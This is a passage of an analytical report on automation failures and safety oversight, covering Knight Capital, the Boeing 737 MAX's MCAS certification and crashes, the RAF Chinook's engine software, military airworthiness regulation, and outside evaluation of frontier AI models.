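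Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days (Associated Press, *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*, 2013). Five days after the failure, a group of investors rescued the company with $400 million in return for shares convertible into about 73 percent of it. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had not waited for a shareholder vote because the delay would have endangered its survival. The following year it merged with Getco, a trading firm that had taken part in the rescue.

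The unintended trades hurt others much less than they hurt Knight. Some investors got worse prices and others got better ones, so other traders gained much of what Knight lost. Trading in at least six stocks was halted by the single-stock pauses that the SEC had introduced after the flash crash, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings*. The S&P 500 ended the day only 0.3 percent lower, the Daily Maverick reported.

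Yet Knight had the same financial reason to be careful before 1 August, and it was not enough. If its managers had put the chance of such a failure at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss would still have been $460,000 a year, far more than the cost of having a second technician check eight servers. Knight was therefore not taking a reasonable gamble. Its reviews had never considered that SMARS might malfunction, and a possible loss cannot motivate people who have not thought of it.

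In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million when trading resumed on Monday. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, as one of them did ten months later.

Liability also works poorly when the loss from a mistake is very large or very small relative to the firm. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If prices had moved twice as far against Knight, it might have found no rescuers, and its customers and trading partners might have shared the loss. For a bank of Citigroup's size, $48 million is a minor expense, although its mistake coincided with a fall in share prices across Europe. The FCA listed Citigroup's own loss among the factors that made the breach less serious. That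 is reasonable if the loss counts as part of the punishment, but it does not measure the harm to other investors.

Regulators had done only somewhat better before these failures. The SEC had required the right safeguard, and the PRA had identified the right weakness, but neither used its rules to punish a firm until after an expensive accident. Hard limits in the software were more effective than liability or the threat of a fine, because they stopped orders that nobody had recognised as mistakes. Liability gave both firms a strong reason to install such limits, but mostly after they had lost money. Liability could not have done even that in the military cases, because the airmen killed by Patriot missiles had no say in how the Army configured its computers.

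## The Boeing 737 MAX and its automatic trim system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed after software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) forced them into dives, each time because of false readings from one sensor. The crashes happened even though Boeing had more to lose from a software fault than Knight Capital did and, unlike Knight, needed a regulator's approval before customers could use its product.

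The most detailed account of the certification is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it reads as if written to assign blame, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a competitor from scratch, so it put larger engines on the 737, a design from 1967 that sits low to the ground. Boeing mounted the engines higher and further forward to keep them clear of the runway.

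This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle raised the nose further. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, the control column also slackened as pilots pulled it back, but FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, then turned to software.

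MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that pilots adjust to keep the aircraft in balance, or "in trim". The control column moves a smaller tail surface, the elevator. MCAS worked as follows:

1. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. If that sensor showed too high an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, for up to 10 seconds at a time.
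3. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with electric trim switches. If the reading was still too high, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.
4. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor and ended the cycle. The pilots then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations with no correction, the control column became too heavy to move. The original version would have needed more than eight activations to move the stabilizer as far as those two did.

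Boeing had already built an MCAS with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. After the crashes, Boeing announced changes that gave the MAX similar safeguards.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified | 737 MAX after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | One | Repeated | One per false reading |
| How pilots override it | Pull back on the column | Trim switches briefly, cutout switches for good | Pull back on the column |

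### Certification on a four-second assumption

Under FAA guidance, a failure is catastrophic if it would probably kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and a single faulty component should never be able to cause such a failure. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation lower, as "hazardous" at worst, which allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unintended activation as a runaway stabilizer, a failure they already trained for, and respond within four seconds. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, found no studies to support it.

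Boeing had evidence that some pilots might not react quickly enough to a runaway stabilizer. In 2012 two of its test pilots tried to handle one in a simulator during a steep turn. One, with a colleague's help, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", because it was too late to stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough", but Boeing did not. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result, but Boeing told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that it could find no record of having shared them with the FAA.

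The test showed that a trained pilot might not respond in time, though two pilots are far too few to show how many crews would. Boeing ran the test more than three years before quadrupling the distance MCAS could move the stabilizer. The simulator sessions were also easier than a real failure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. These include the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

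Boeing's engineers raised the right questions during development. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS "shuts down immediately". A third engineer wrote that a pilot might fight MCAS and leave the aircraft badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety problem. A review meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed. The MAX's chief project engineer, who approved MCAS, later told the committee that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the ten-second test.

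The sensors were known to be vulnerable. The committee cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other objects had damaged such sensors on US aircraft.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. In 2013 a group of employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system.

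On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

Boeing replied to the committee that it had never hidden MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly told regulators about the system, called it new and disclosed that it now worked at low speeds. FAA staff had also watched the expanded version in test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review most convincingly explains why the FAA still missed the danger, finding that Boeing gave the information in fragments to separate FAA groups and did not update some certification documents after the redesign. The FAA had also left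 approval of the main safety analyses to Boeing's own staff.

An FAA office reviewed MCAS in early 2019 and found gaps in the paperwork but no breach of the rules, though the FAA never finished the review. The agency's new head, Stephen Dickson, defended the certification process (Kerley, Kaji and Vann, 2019, *FAA chief tells lawmakers aircraft certification system 'is not broken'*). The committee argued that if an aircraft model could meet every rule and still crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. The committee's argument is stronger, because the draft review implies that the FAA could have applied its rules correctly and still approved the design.

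### Two Lion Air flights

The first aircraft to crash was almost new, with 443 flights recorded by Aviation Safety Network. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read much too high. The mechanic later produced photographs as proof of the repair, but investigators determined that they showed another aircraft.

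On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised the problem and told them to use the cutout switches. They regained control, trimmed by hand and landed safely.

This near miss was the best chance to prevent the accident, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the airspeed and altitude warnings and left out the most important facts: the stick shaker, the moving stabilizer and the cutout switches. Indonesian investigators thought that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft because of faults on its earlier flights, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. They also found that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

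An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have pointed mechanics to the cause. Boeing had meant to include one on every MAX, but a software error disabled it on more than 80 percent of the fleet, including this aircraft. Boeing had known of the error since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

The next morning a new crew took off from Jakarta as Flight 610. The false reading set off the stick shaker and several other warnings. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered most of these activations with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

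Indonesia's final report, published a year later, blamed shortcomings in design, certification and the airline's maintenance, as well as pilot errors, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019). The investigators said nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the automated system malfunctioned (Euronews, 2019).

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

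On 10 March 2019, Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The aircraft had no known faults, but its left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times.

By then pilots had instructions for this failure, and Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019 shows that the crew used the cutout switches. But the engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail apparently made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. The flight data suggest that the pilots then switched the electric trim back on, which also restored power to MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board.

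Investigators still disagree about parts of the Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 accident. In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopian investigators attributed the false angle-of-attack readings to electrical faults in the aircraft and treated MCAS, the automatic trim system, as the cause of the crash. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but thought that a collision, probably with a bird, had broken the angle-of-attack sensor. It also objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's performance, and thought the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

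### The dispute over the pilots

Boeing defended the design by arguing that MCAS did not depend on a single component, because the pilots were a backup. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official replied that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

The flight from Denpasar gives Boeing some support, since its crew saved the aircraft with an existing procedure and without knowing about MCAS. But a third pilot, whom most flights don't carry, helped them. The Lion Air pilots who crashed were also experienced, with more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s. The NTSB found that the pilots on the two accident flights and the flight from Denpasar responded differently each time, and never as Boeing had assumed. The committee also cites a 2016 dissertation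 from the University of North Dakota, which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

The NTSB may be right that better flying would have saved Flight 302, but this does little to justify the design. Boeing had justified relying on a single sensor by assuming that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, so it needed good evidence that nearly all crews would do so. It had also made their task harder by leaving MCAS out of the manual. In Scharre's terms, the pilots could not control a system whose behaviour they had no way to predict.

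### The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the stabilizer eight days after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, and neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing finally described the system to airlines on 10 November.

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. They assumed that, with the directive in force, 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly, and forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The public learned of the forecast a year later, at a hearing covered in AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019).

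The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that the FAA "rolled the dice" by letting the MAX fly, as quoted by Polek (2019), in *737 Max Certification Process Will Run into 2020*. The committee's report described the forecast as one crash every two years. That is the average for the full fleet, however, and in December 2018 the fleet was less than a tenth of that size. The forecast can be scaled down in three steps:

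1. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years. Fifteen crashes would then mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years.
2. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. At a steady pace of delivery, about 330 aircraft were in service on average during the 97 days between the estimate and the second crash. Together they accumulated about 88 aircraft-years.
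3. Dividing 88 by 9,600 gives a 0.9 percent chance of a crash in those 97 days.

The result depends on the assumption that all 4,800 aircraft would be in service for the full 30 years. If the average fleet were half as large, the same 15 crashes would imply a chance of about 2 percent.

The FAA expected Boeing to have a correction ready by July 2019 and never meant the aircraft to fly unchanged for 30 years. If deliveries had continued at the same pace, the chance of a crash by the end of that month would have been about 3 percent. This helps explain why officials thought they could wait, though the risk was still high by aviation standards. If each aircraft flies 4,000 hours a year, one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years is about 26 times the usual certification limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

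The forecast's weakest input was the 1 pilot in 100. If only 1 false activation in 100 led to a crash, then 15 crashes implied 1,500 false activations, or one for every 96 aircraft-years. The fleet of late 2018 would have had one about every three and a half months. FAA staff were therefore, in effect, expecting roughly one more false activation before the date of the second crash, and one occurred. Their estimate of how often sensors would fail looks reasonable. The chance of a crash depended almost entirely on the pilots:

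| Assumed share of crews who fail to respond properly | Chance of a crash in the 97 days |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 37% |

When FAA staff made the forecast, MCAS was known to have activated falsely on two flights, one of which had crashed. If 99 percent of crews could handle a false activation, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights was only 2 percent. The two flights were an imperfect guide to later ones, because the directive gave later crews information that the Lion Air pilots had lacked. Even so, neither those flights nor Boeing's simulator test, of which the FAA was apparently unaware, supported a failure rate as low as 1 in 100.

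Congress later asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the FAA's method. Their *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) criticised the quality of the data and the treatment of human performance, and called on the FAA to analyse the uncertainty in its results. The MAX forecast needed such an analysis because its single figure of 15 crashes did not show that the short-term risk could have been 1 percent or more than a third, depending on a number that nobody had measured.

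### Two decisions about grounding

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA decided that pilots could manage the risk until Boeing changed the software. Ali Bahrami, its head of safety, told the committee that the discoveries about MCAS had not alarmed him, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. Boeing told the pilots' union in late November that the software fix might take about six weeks. In January 2019 it still proposed teaching pilots about the revised MCAS only through written material. On 14 February, Bahrami and colleagues described the accident to DeFazio as a "one-off".

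The FAA had less excuse for waiting after the second crash. On 11 March, it told other countries that it had no data to act on. By the next day, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and elsewhere had grounded the MAX, but the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". On 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths, and reported that a part from the wreckage showed the flaps were retracted, a condition for MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the aircraft that day, 135 days after the first crash.

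The other regulators had no more data than the FAA did, but they grounded the aircraft until someone showed that it was safe. The FAA waited for evidence that it was unsafe before grounding it. The FAA's own forecast was a reason to ground the aircraft without waiting for that evidence. A second crash so soon should have cast doubt on the assumption about pilots, even before investigators could rule out other causes.

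The FAA kept the MAX grounded until November 2020. Boeing said its software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again".

### The A320 in 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. They recovered control and diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital, but nobody died. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

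On 28 November, Airbus warned airlines that about 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family could have the same weakness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to correct it before the aircraft carried passengers again. Most aircraft needed an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to install, while others needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

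The regulators' first response was faster in 2018, when the FAA issued a directive nine days after the Lion Air crash, but that directive only told pilots what to do if MCAS malfunctioned. The A320 order removed the suspected fault after a single event that killed nobody, rather than relying on the next crew to recover as the JetBlue pilots had.

Cost explains part of the difference. Returning to earlier software had made Knight Capital's failure worse, but for most A320s it was a quick and safe repair. Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS that would have solved its problem, so an equivalent order in 2018 would have grounded the whole MAX fleet until MCAS was redesigned. The A320 response also carried risk, because the affected aircraft accumulated about 480 aircraft-years in service in the 29 days before the order, more than five times as many as the MAX fleet did between the FAA's forecast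 and the second crash.

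## When the body that buys or builds a system also certifies it

Boeing employees approved the 737 MAX's main safety analyses on behalf of the FAA, but the FAA did not buy or operate the aircraft. A defence ministry often buys and operates an aircraft and also decides whether it is safe. If the ministry refuses approval, it delays its own programme and leaves its squadrons short of aircraft.

### The Chinook's engine software

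In the early 1990s Britain's Ministry of Defence sent the Royal Air Force's Chinook transport helicopters back to Boeing to be rebuilt to a new standard, the Mk 2 or HC-2. Each engine got a computer that regulated its fuel, the Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC). Too much fuel could make the engine accelerate out of control, and too little could shut it down. The backup mode also relied on software.

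Philip, Forsyth and colleagues (2011), in *The Mull of Kintyre Review*, describe how such an aircraft got its approval:

1. The ministry's test establishment at Boscombe Down flew the aircraft and gave advice.
2. A project team in the Procurement Executive, the ministry's buying arm, assembled the safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe enough for its job.
3. A senior official in the same buying arm, the Controller Aircraft, issued a release that set the aircraft's limits.
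4. The RAF's Assistant Chief of the Air Staff authorised squadrons to fly it.

Boscombe Down had no delivery date to meet, but it could not block a release.

In 1993 an outside contractor, EDS-Scicon, began checking the FADEC code. It gave up after examining less than 20 percent and finding 485 anomalies, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. If the rest of the code was similar, the whole program contained more than 2,400. Many of these may have been harmless, and about 150 of those found concerned gaps in the documentation. One anomaly particularly worried the reviewers. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) reports that the software worked only because of an undocumented feature of its Intel processor, which an internal memo called "positively dangerous". Hawker Siddeley, which had written the software, gave an assurance that the code behaved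 correctly, but this did not satisfy EDS-Scicon.

Boscombe Down then declined to support the release. Its engineers could not verify the software, so they could not quantify the risk, and they considered a rewrite essential. They recommended that crews make extra checks before takeoff and land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup mode. They also recommended that the helicopter weigh no more than 18 tonnes, against a design limit of 24.5, so that it could land on one engine.

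On 9 November 1993 the Controller Aircraft, Sir Donald Spiers, issued an interim release that made the precautions compulsory, without waiting for new software. The ministry had therefore accepted the advice to the extent of reducing payload, but not the delay that it would also have required. In evidence to Parliament, Computer Weekly said that a rewrite would have disrupted the upgrade's timetable when few Chinooks were available, and that senior RAF officers thought Boscombe Down was exaggerating. The magazine was campaigning against the ministry's account, but the timetable is a believable motive. Philip and colleagues themselves call the changeover "fraught and to some degree chaotic".

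### A warning on the day of the crash

Engines on the new Chinooks soon began to malfunction. Some shut down during ground checks of the backup mode, and one ran out of control. In May 1994 an engine overheated at least three times during an undemanding flight. Investigations of earlier incidents had ended with "no fault found".

On 2 June 1994 Boscombe Down's helicopter test squadron wrote to the Chinook project manager. Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash* (2009) prints the letter in full. The squadron refused to authorise further test flights until the faults were explained and corrected. It also wanted the RAF advised "in the strongest possible terms" to stop flying the Mk 2. The squadron could ground its own test aircraft but not the RAF's, although it thought RAF crews were probably at higher risk because its test crews planned their flights around the danger and RAF crews had "no such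 luxury".

Just before six o'clock that evening, Chinook ZD576 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Most were senior police, army and intelligence staff from Northern Ireland. The helicopter had flown only 57 hours since its upgrade. A letter written that day was unlikely to stop the flight, but the ministry had known of the main objections since 1993.

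Nobody has proved that the software contributed to the crash. The helicopter carried no voice or flight data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. According to Hansard (2000), ministers argued that FADEC could not have been a factor because both engines were running normally at impact. The civilian engineer who examined the wreckage found no malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly in an altimeter, but could not confirm that the aircraft had been working properly. In 2002 a House of Lords committee concluded that it could not rule out an engine surge caused by FADEC, according to Computer Weekly's *Victory! Lords confirm CW stand*. Low cloud also covered the hill that evening. Philip and colleagues concluded that the RAF's board of inquiry had been right not to settle on a definite cause, so ZD576 should not be counted as a confirmed automation accident.

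The certification can be judged without knowing what caused the crash. Later in 1994, the manufacturer made nine changes to the software. According to Hansard (2001), one was meant to prevent engines from shutting down and another to prevent them from running away, the two kinds of failure that the test squadron had reported. The full release did not come until September 1998. In 2000, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that there had been good grounds for doubting the Mk 2's safety at the time ZD576 crashed.

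Some evidence supported the ministry's position. Boscombe Down resumed testing in October 1994 without asking for new limits, and the Commons Defence Committee thought in 1998 that the fleet was operating reasonably safely. But when the ministry rejected the Public Accounts Committee's criticism, it pointed out that the upgrade had arrived on time, below budget and with better performance than the RAF had asked for. Those are a buyer's measures of success, and they do not show that the software had been verified.

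### Nimrod and the Military Aviation Authority

Reform came after a different accident, one not caused by automation. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to review the wider causes.

Haddon-Cave mainly criticized the Nimrod's safety case, which should have identified the danger from the pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

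QinetiQ took over Boscombe Down's testing work when the government privatised much of its defence research. In 1993, before privatisation, Boscombe Down's staff had refused to endorse an aircraft they could not verify. A decade later, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, did not stop a safety case full of errors. Two cases cannot show that privatisation caused the difference, but they do show that calling an adviser independent guarantees little about how well it will check a system.

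Haddon-Cave recommended a single airworthiness regulator for all three services, separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft. In a statement on the government's response (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*), he welcomed its acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened on 1 April 2010. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, the government adjusted his proposal for who authorises an aircraft's release to service.

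The MAA keeps the regulator separate from the project team, which the Chinook programme did not do. But it is still part of the Ministry of Defence, so a minister who badly wants an aircraft in service is also responsible for the body that might object. South Africa's army had a simpler version of this conflict at Lohatla, because it had accepted its own anti-aircraft guns for service.

### The Pentagon's test office

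The US Congress tried another remedy in 1983. Suspecting that the armed services tested their weapons poorly and told Congress too little about the results, it created a separate office in the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The services still run the tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether a weapon works under realistic conditions. Full production must normally wait for this report, but an unfavourable report doesn't block it.

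In a memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. He argued that much of the office's work was redundant, went beyond what the law required and slowed the delivery of weapons. The order reduced the staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise (POGO, *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, 2025).

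GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts and of programmes on the office's oversight list. Dividing one by the other gives a rough idea of the workload:

| | Programmes overseen | Civilian posts | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 265 | 89 | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | 173 | 30 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |

By January 2026 the workload per post was not much heavier than before the cut, partly because the office had regained 15 posts and partly because it was overseeing 92 fewer programmes. GAO found several reasons for the drop in programmes, so the staff cut does not explain all of it. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of classified weapons and of "middle tier" programmes, which follow a faster route into service. Fast programmes need an outside tester more than most, because they leave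 less time to find faults in other ways.

Hegseth was right that the services already have their own testers. The history of Patriot suggests that such testing is not enough on its own, since Army exercises repeatedly revealed the friendly-fire problem before 2003 and the Army did not solve it. That history is also a problem for DOT&E's defenders, because the office existed throughout those years and its reports did not lead to a solution either.

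### Approval for autonomous weapons

A separate Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once activated. The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review. If a similar rule had governed the 737 MAX, Boeing could not have quadrupled MCAS's authority without another safety review.

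The rule has large gaps, though. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, as Aegis and Patriot do in their automatic modes. Officials can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little since then about which weapons it has reviewed. The reviewers all work for the Pentagon, and one member of the working group that advises them comes from the shrunken DOT&E.

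On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes this as an effort to keep pace with AI. A yearly review could be an improvement, because a rule written for one generation of software may not suit the next. The danger is that the department will use the revision to shorten testing. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the department shortened testing.

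### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

US law has long let the FAA delegate certification work to private individuals. The FAA used to appoint them itself, but under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. By the time of the MAX crashes, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees. Their job was to judge Boeing's designs as the FAA would, while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey obtained by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

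The FAA defends delegation by saying it could not do the work alone. Dan Elwell, its acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Expertise is also part of the argument, because a manufacturer's engineers know a new design better than any outsider can, and the FAA struggles to hire specialists whom the industry pays more.

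This is a good argument for delegating routine work, but it does not explain the MAX. Engineers don't need rare expertise to see the danger in a system that relies on one sensor and can repeatedly push an aircraft's nose down. The FAA's engineers needed someone to show them the whole design. They could also find serious problems themselves. FAA specialists objected that debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, and according to the House committee, FAA managers overruled them after Boeing resisted a change. More experts would not have helped if their managers were not prepared to back them.

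Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf in such a company.
- Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work, and the employees may speak to the FAA directly.
- Manufacturers must disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots.
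- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

The last two requirements address the main failures in the certification of MCAS. Employees are less well protected. An expert panel created under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere, but that retaliation was still possible.

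The FAA has since returned some powers to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's delegation for three years. On 29 September it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA had issued all the certificates for the MAX since 2019 and for the 787 since 2022. It said the change would free its inspectors to watch production more closely.

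These certificates confirm that each new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. They are a check on manufacturing, which had become a concern after a panel blew off a new MAX in flight in January 2024. This check would not have caught the fault in MCAS, because it was part of the design the FAA had approved. The 2025 decision therefore reversed a restriction on Boeing's factories but did not change the rules for approving designs.

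Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. Outside testers began to get closer access in late 2026. Anthropic gave six staff at METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other assessors. The assessors can publish their findings, though the companies can redact some material. METR soon used its position to object that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A developer that hires its own auditor has much the same relationship with it as the Nimrod team had with QinetiQ. Neither the assessors nor the auditors have a right to block a release.

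### Objections and the power to refuse

Of the cases here, the Chinook drew the clearest independent objections. Boscombe Down and EDS-Scicon examined its software separately, reached similar conclusions and put them in writing before the aircraft entered service. The FAA received no comparable objections about MCAS. Boeing's engineers raised some of the right questions, but only with one another, and colleagues with an interest in the schedule settled them. On this evidence, a military buyer with its own test establishment was better at finding faults than a civil regulator that relied on the manufacturer.

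The ministry did less with what it found. Boscombe Down knew about the problem but could not refuse the release. The civil failure was easier to repair because the FAA already had the power to refuse and needed more information, which Congress could order manufacturers to disclose. Britain had to create a regulator with that power, and did so only 16 years after Boscombe Down's objections. The United States still has no equivalent for its weapons, and since 2025 its test office has had fewer people to raise objections.

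## Whether human operators more often caught or caused errors

In the cases described so far, operators contributed to the harm more often than they prevented it, but the balance depends heavily on whether near misses count. Operators of a system in service may have only minutes or seconds to catch an error, whereas Boscombe Down had months to study the Chinook's software before it objected.

### Operators' roles, case by case

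Operators here are the people who ran or supervised a system while it was working, not those who designed, maintained or approved it. The table sorts their roles as follows:

- They **caught** a failure if they recognised it or regained control in time to prevent deaths or a major loss.
- They **caused** the harm or the danger if their own decision led to it and they could have acted otherwise, whether or not they deserved blame.
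- They **made it worse** if their response added to a failure already under way.
- They had **no real chance** if they lacked the time or information to prevent it.

The first ten cases are military and the other seven civilian.

| Case | Outcome | Operators' role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Near miss | No real chance | The bomber broke up, and only a switch kept the bomb from exploding. |
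| NORAD test data, 1979 | Near miss | Caught | Officers checked the warning against satellites and radars. |
| NORAD chip, 1980 | Near miss | Caught | The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense. |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Near miss | Caught | Petrov distrusted a new system that reported only five missiles. |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Accident | Caused | The crew reported a descent although Aegis had the correct altitude. |
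| Dhahran, 1991 | Accident | No real chance | Nobody had told the crew how often to restart the system. |
| Tornado, 2003 | Accident | Caused | The crew fired within about a minute, and waiting would probably have exposed the error. |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Accident | Caused | An order from the command centre led to the launch. |
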